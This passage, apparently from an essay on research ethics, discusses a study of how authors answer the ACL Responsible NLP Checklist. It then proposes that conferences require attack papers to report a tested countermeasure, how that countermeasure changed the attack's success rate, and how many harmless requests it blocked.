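Checklists alone have not fixed the problem. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear alongside accepted papers, so anyone can now read authors' answers and reasons. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers at that conference and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Of the justifications for answering "No", 44.9% were empty, too brief or otherwise poor. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

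Jinnath and Zhao think that no author should dismiss the risks. That seems too strict, because a paper on, say, parsing grammar may have few risks worth discussing. The empty justifications and contradictions are harder to excuse, and they suggest that authors would give similar answers to a new box marked "Does the paper include a defence?" Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but authors can meet it with the general suggestions that many attack papers already contain.

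Asking for a measurement would be harder to evade than asking for a defence. A conference could ask researchers who submit an attack which simple countermeasure they tested, how it changed the attack's success rate, and how many harmless requests it blocked. Researchers who tested none would have to explain why. A team that attacked only a closed service might have a good reason, but one that also ran its attack on an open model such as FLUX.1 usually would not.
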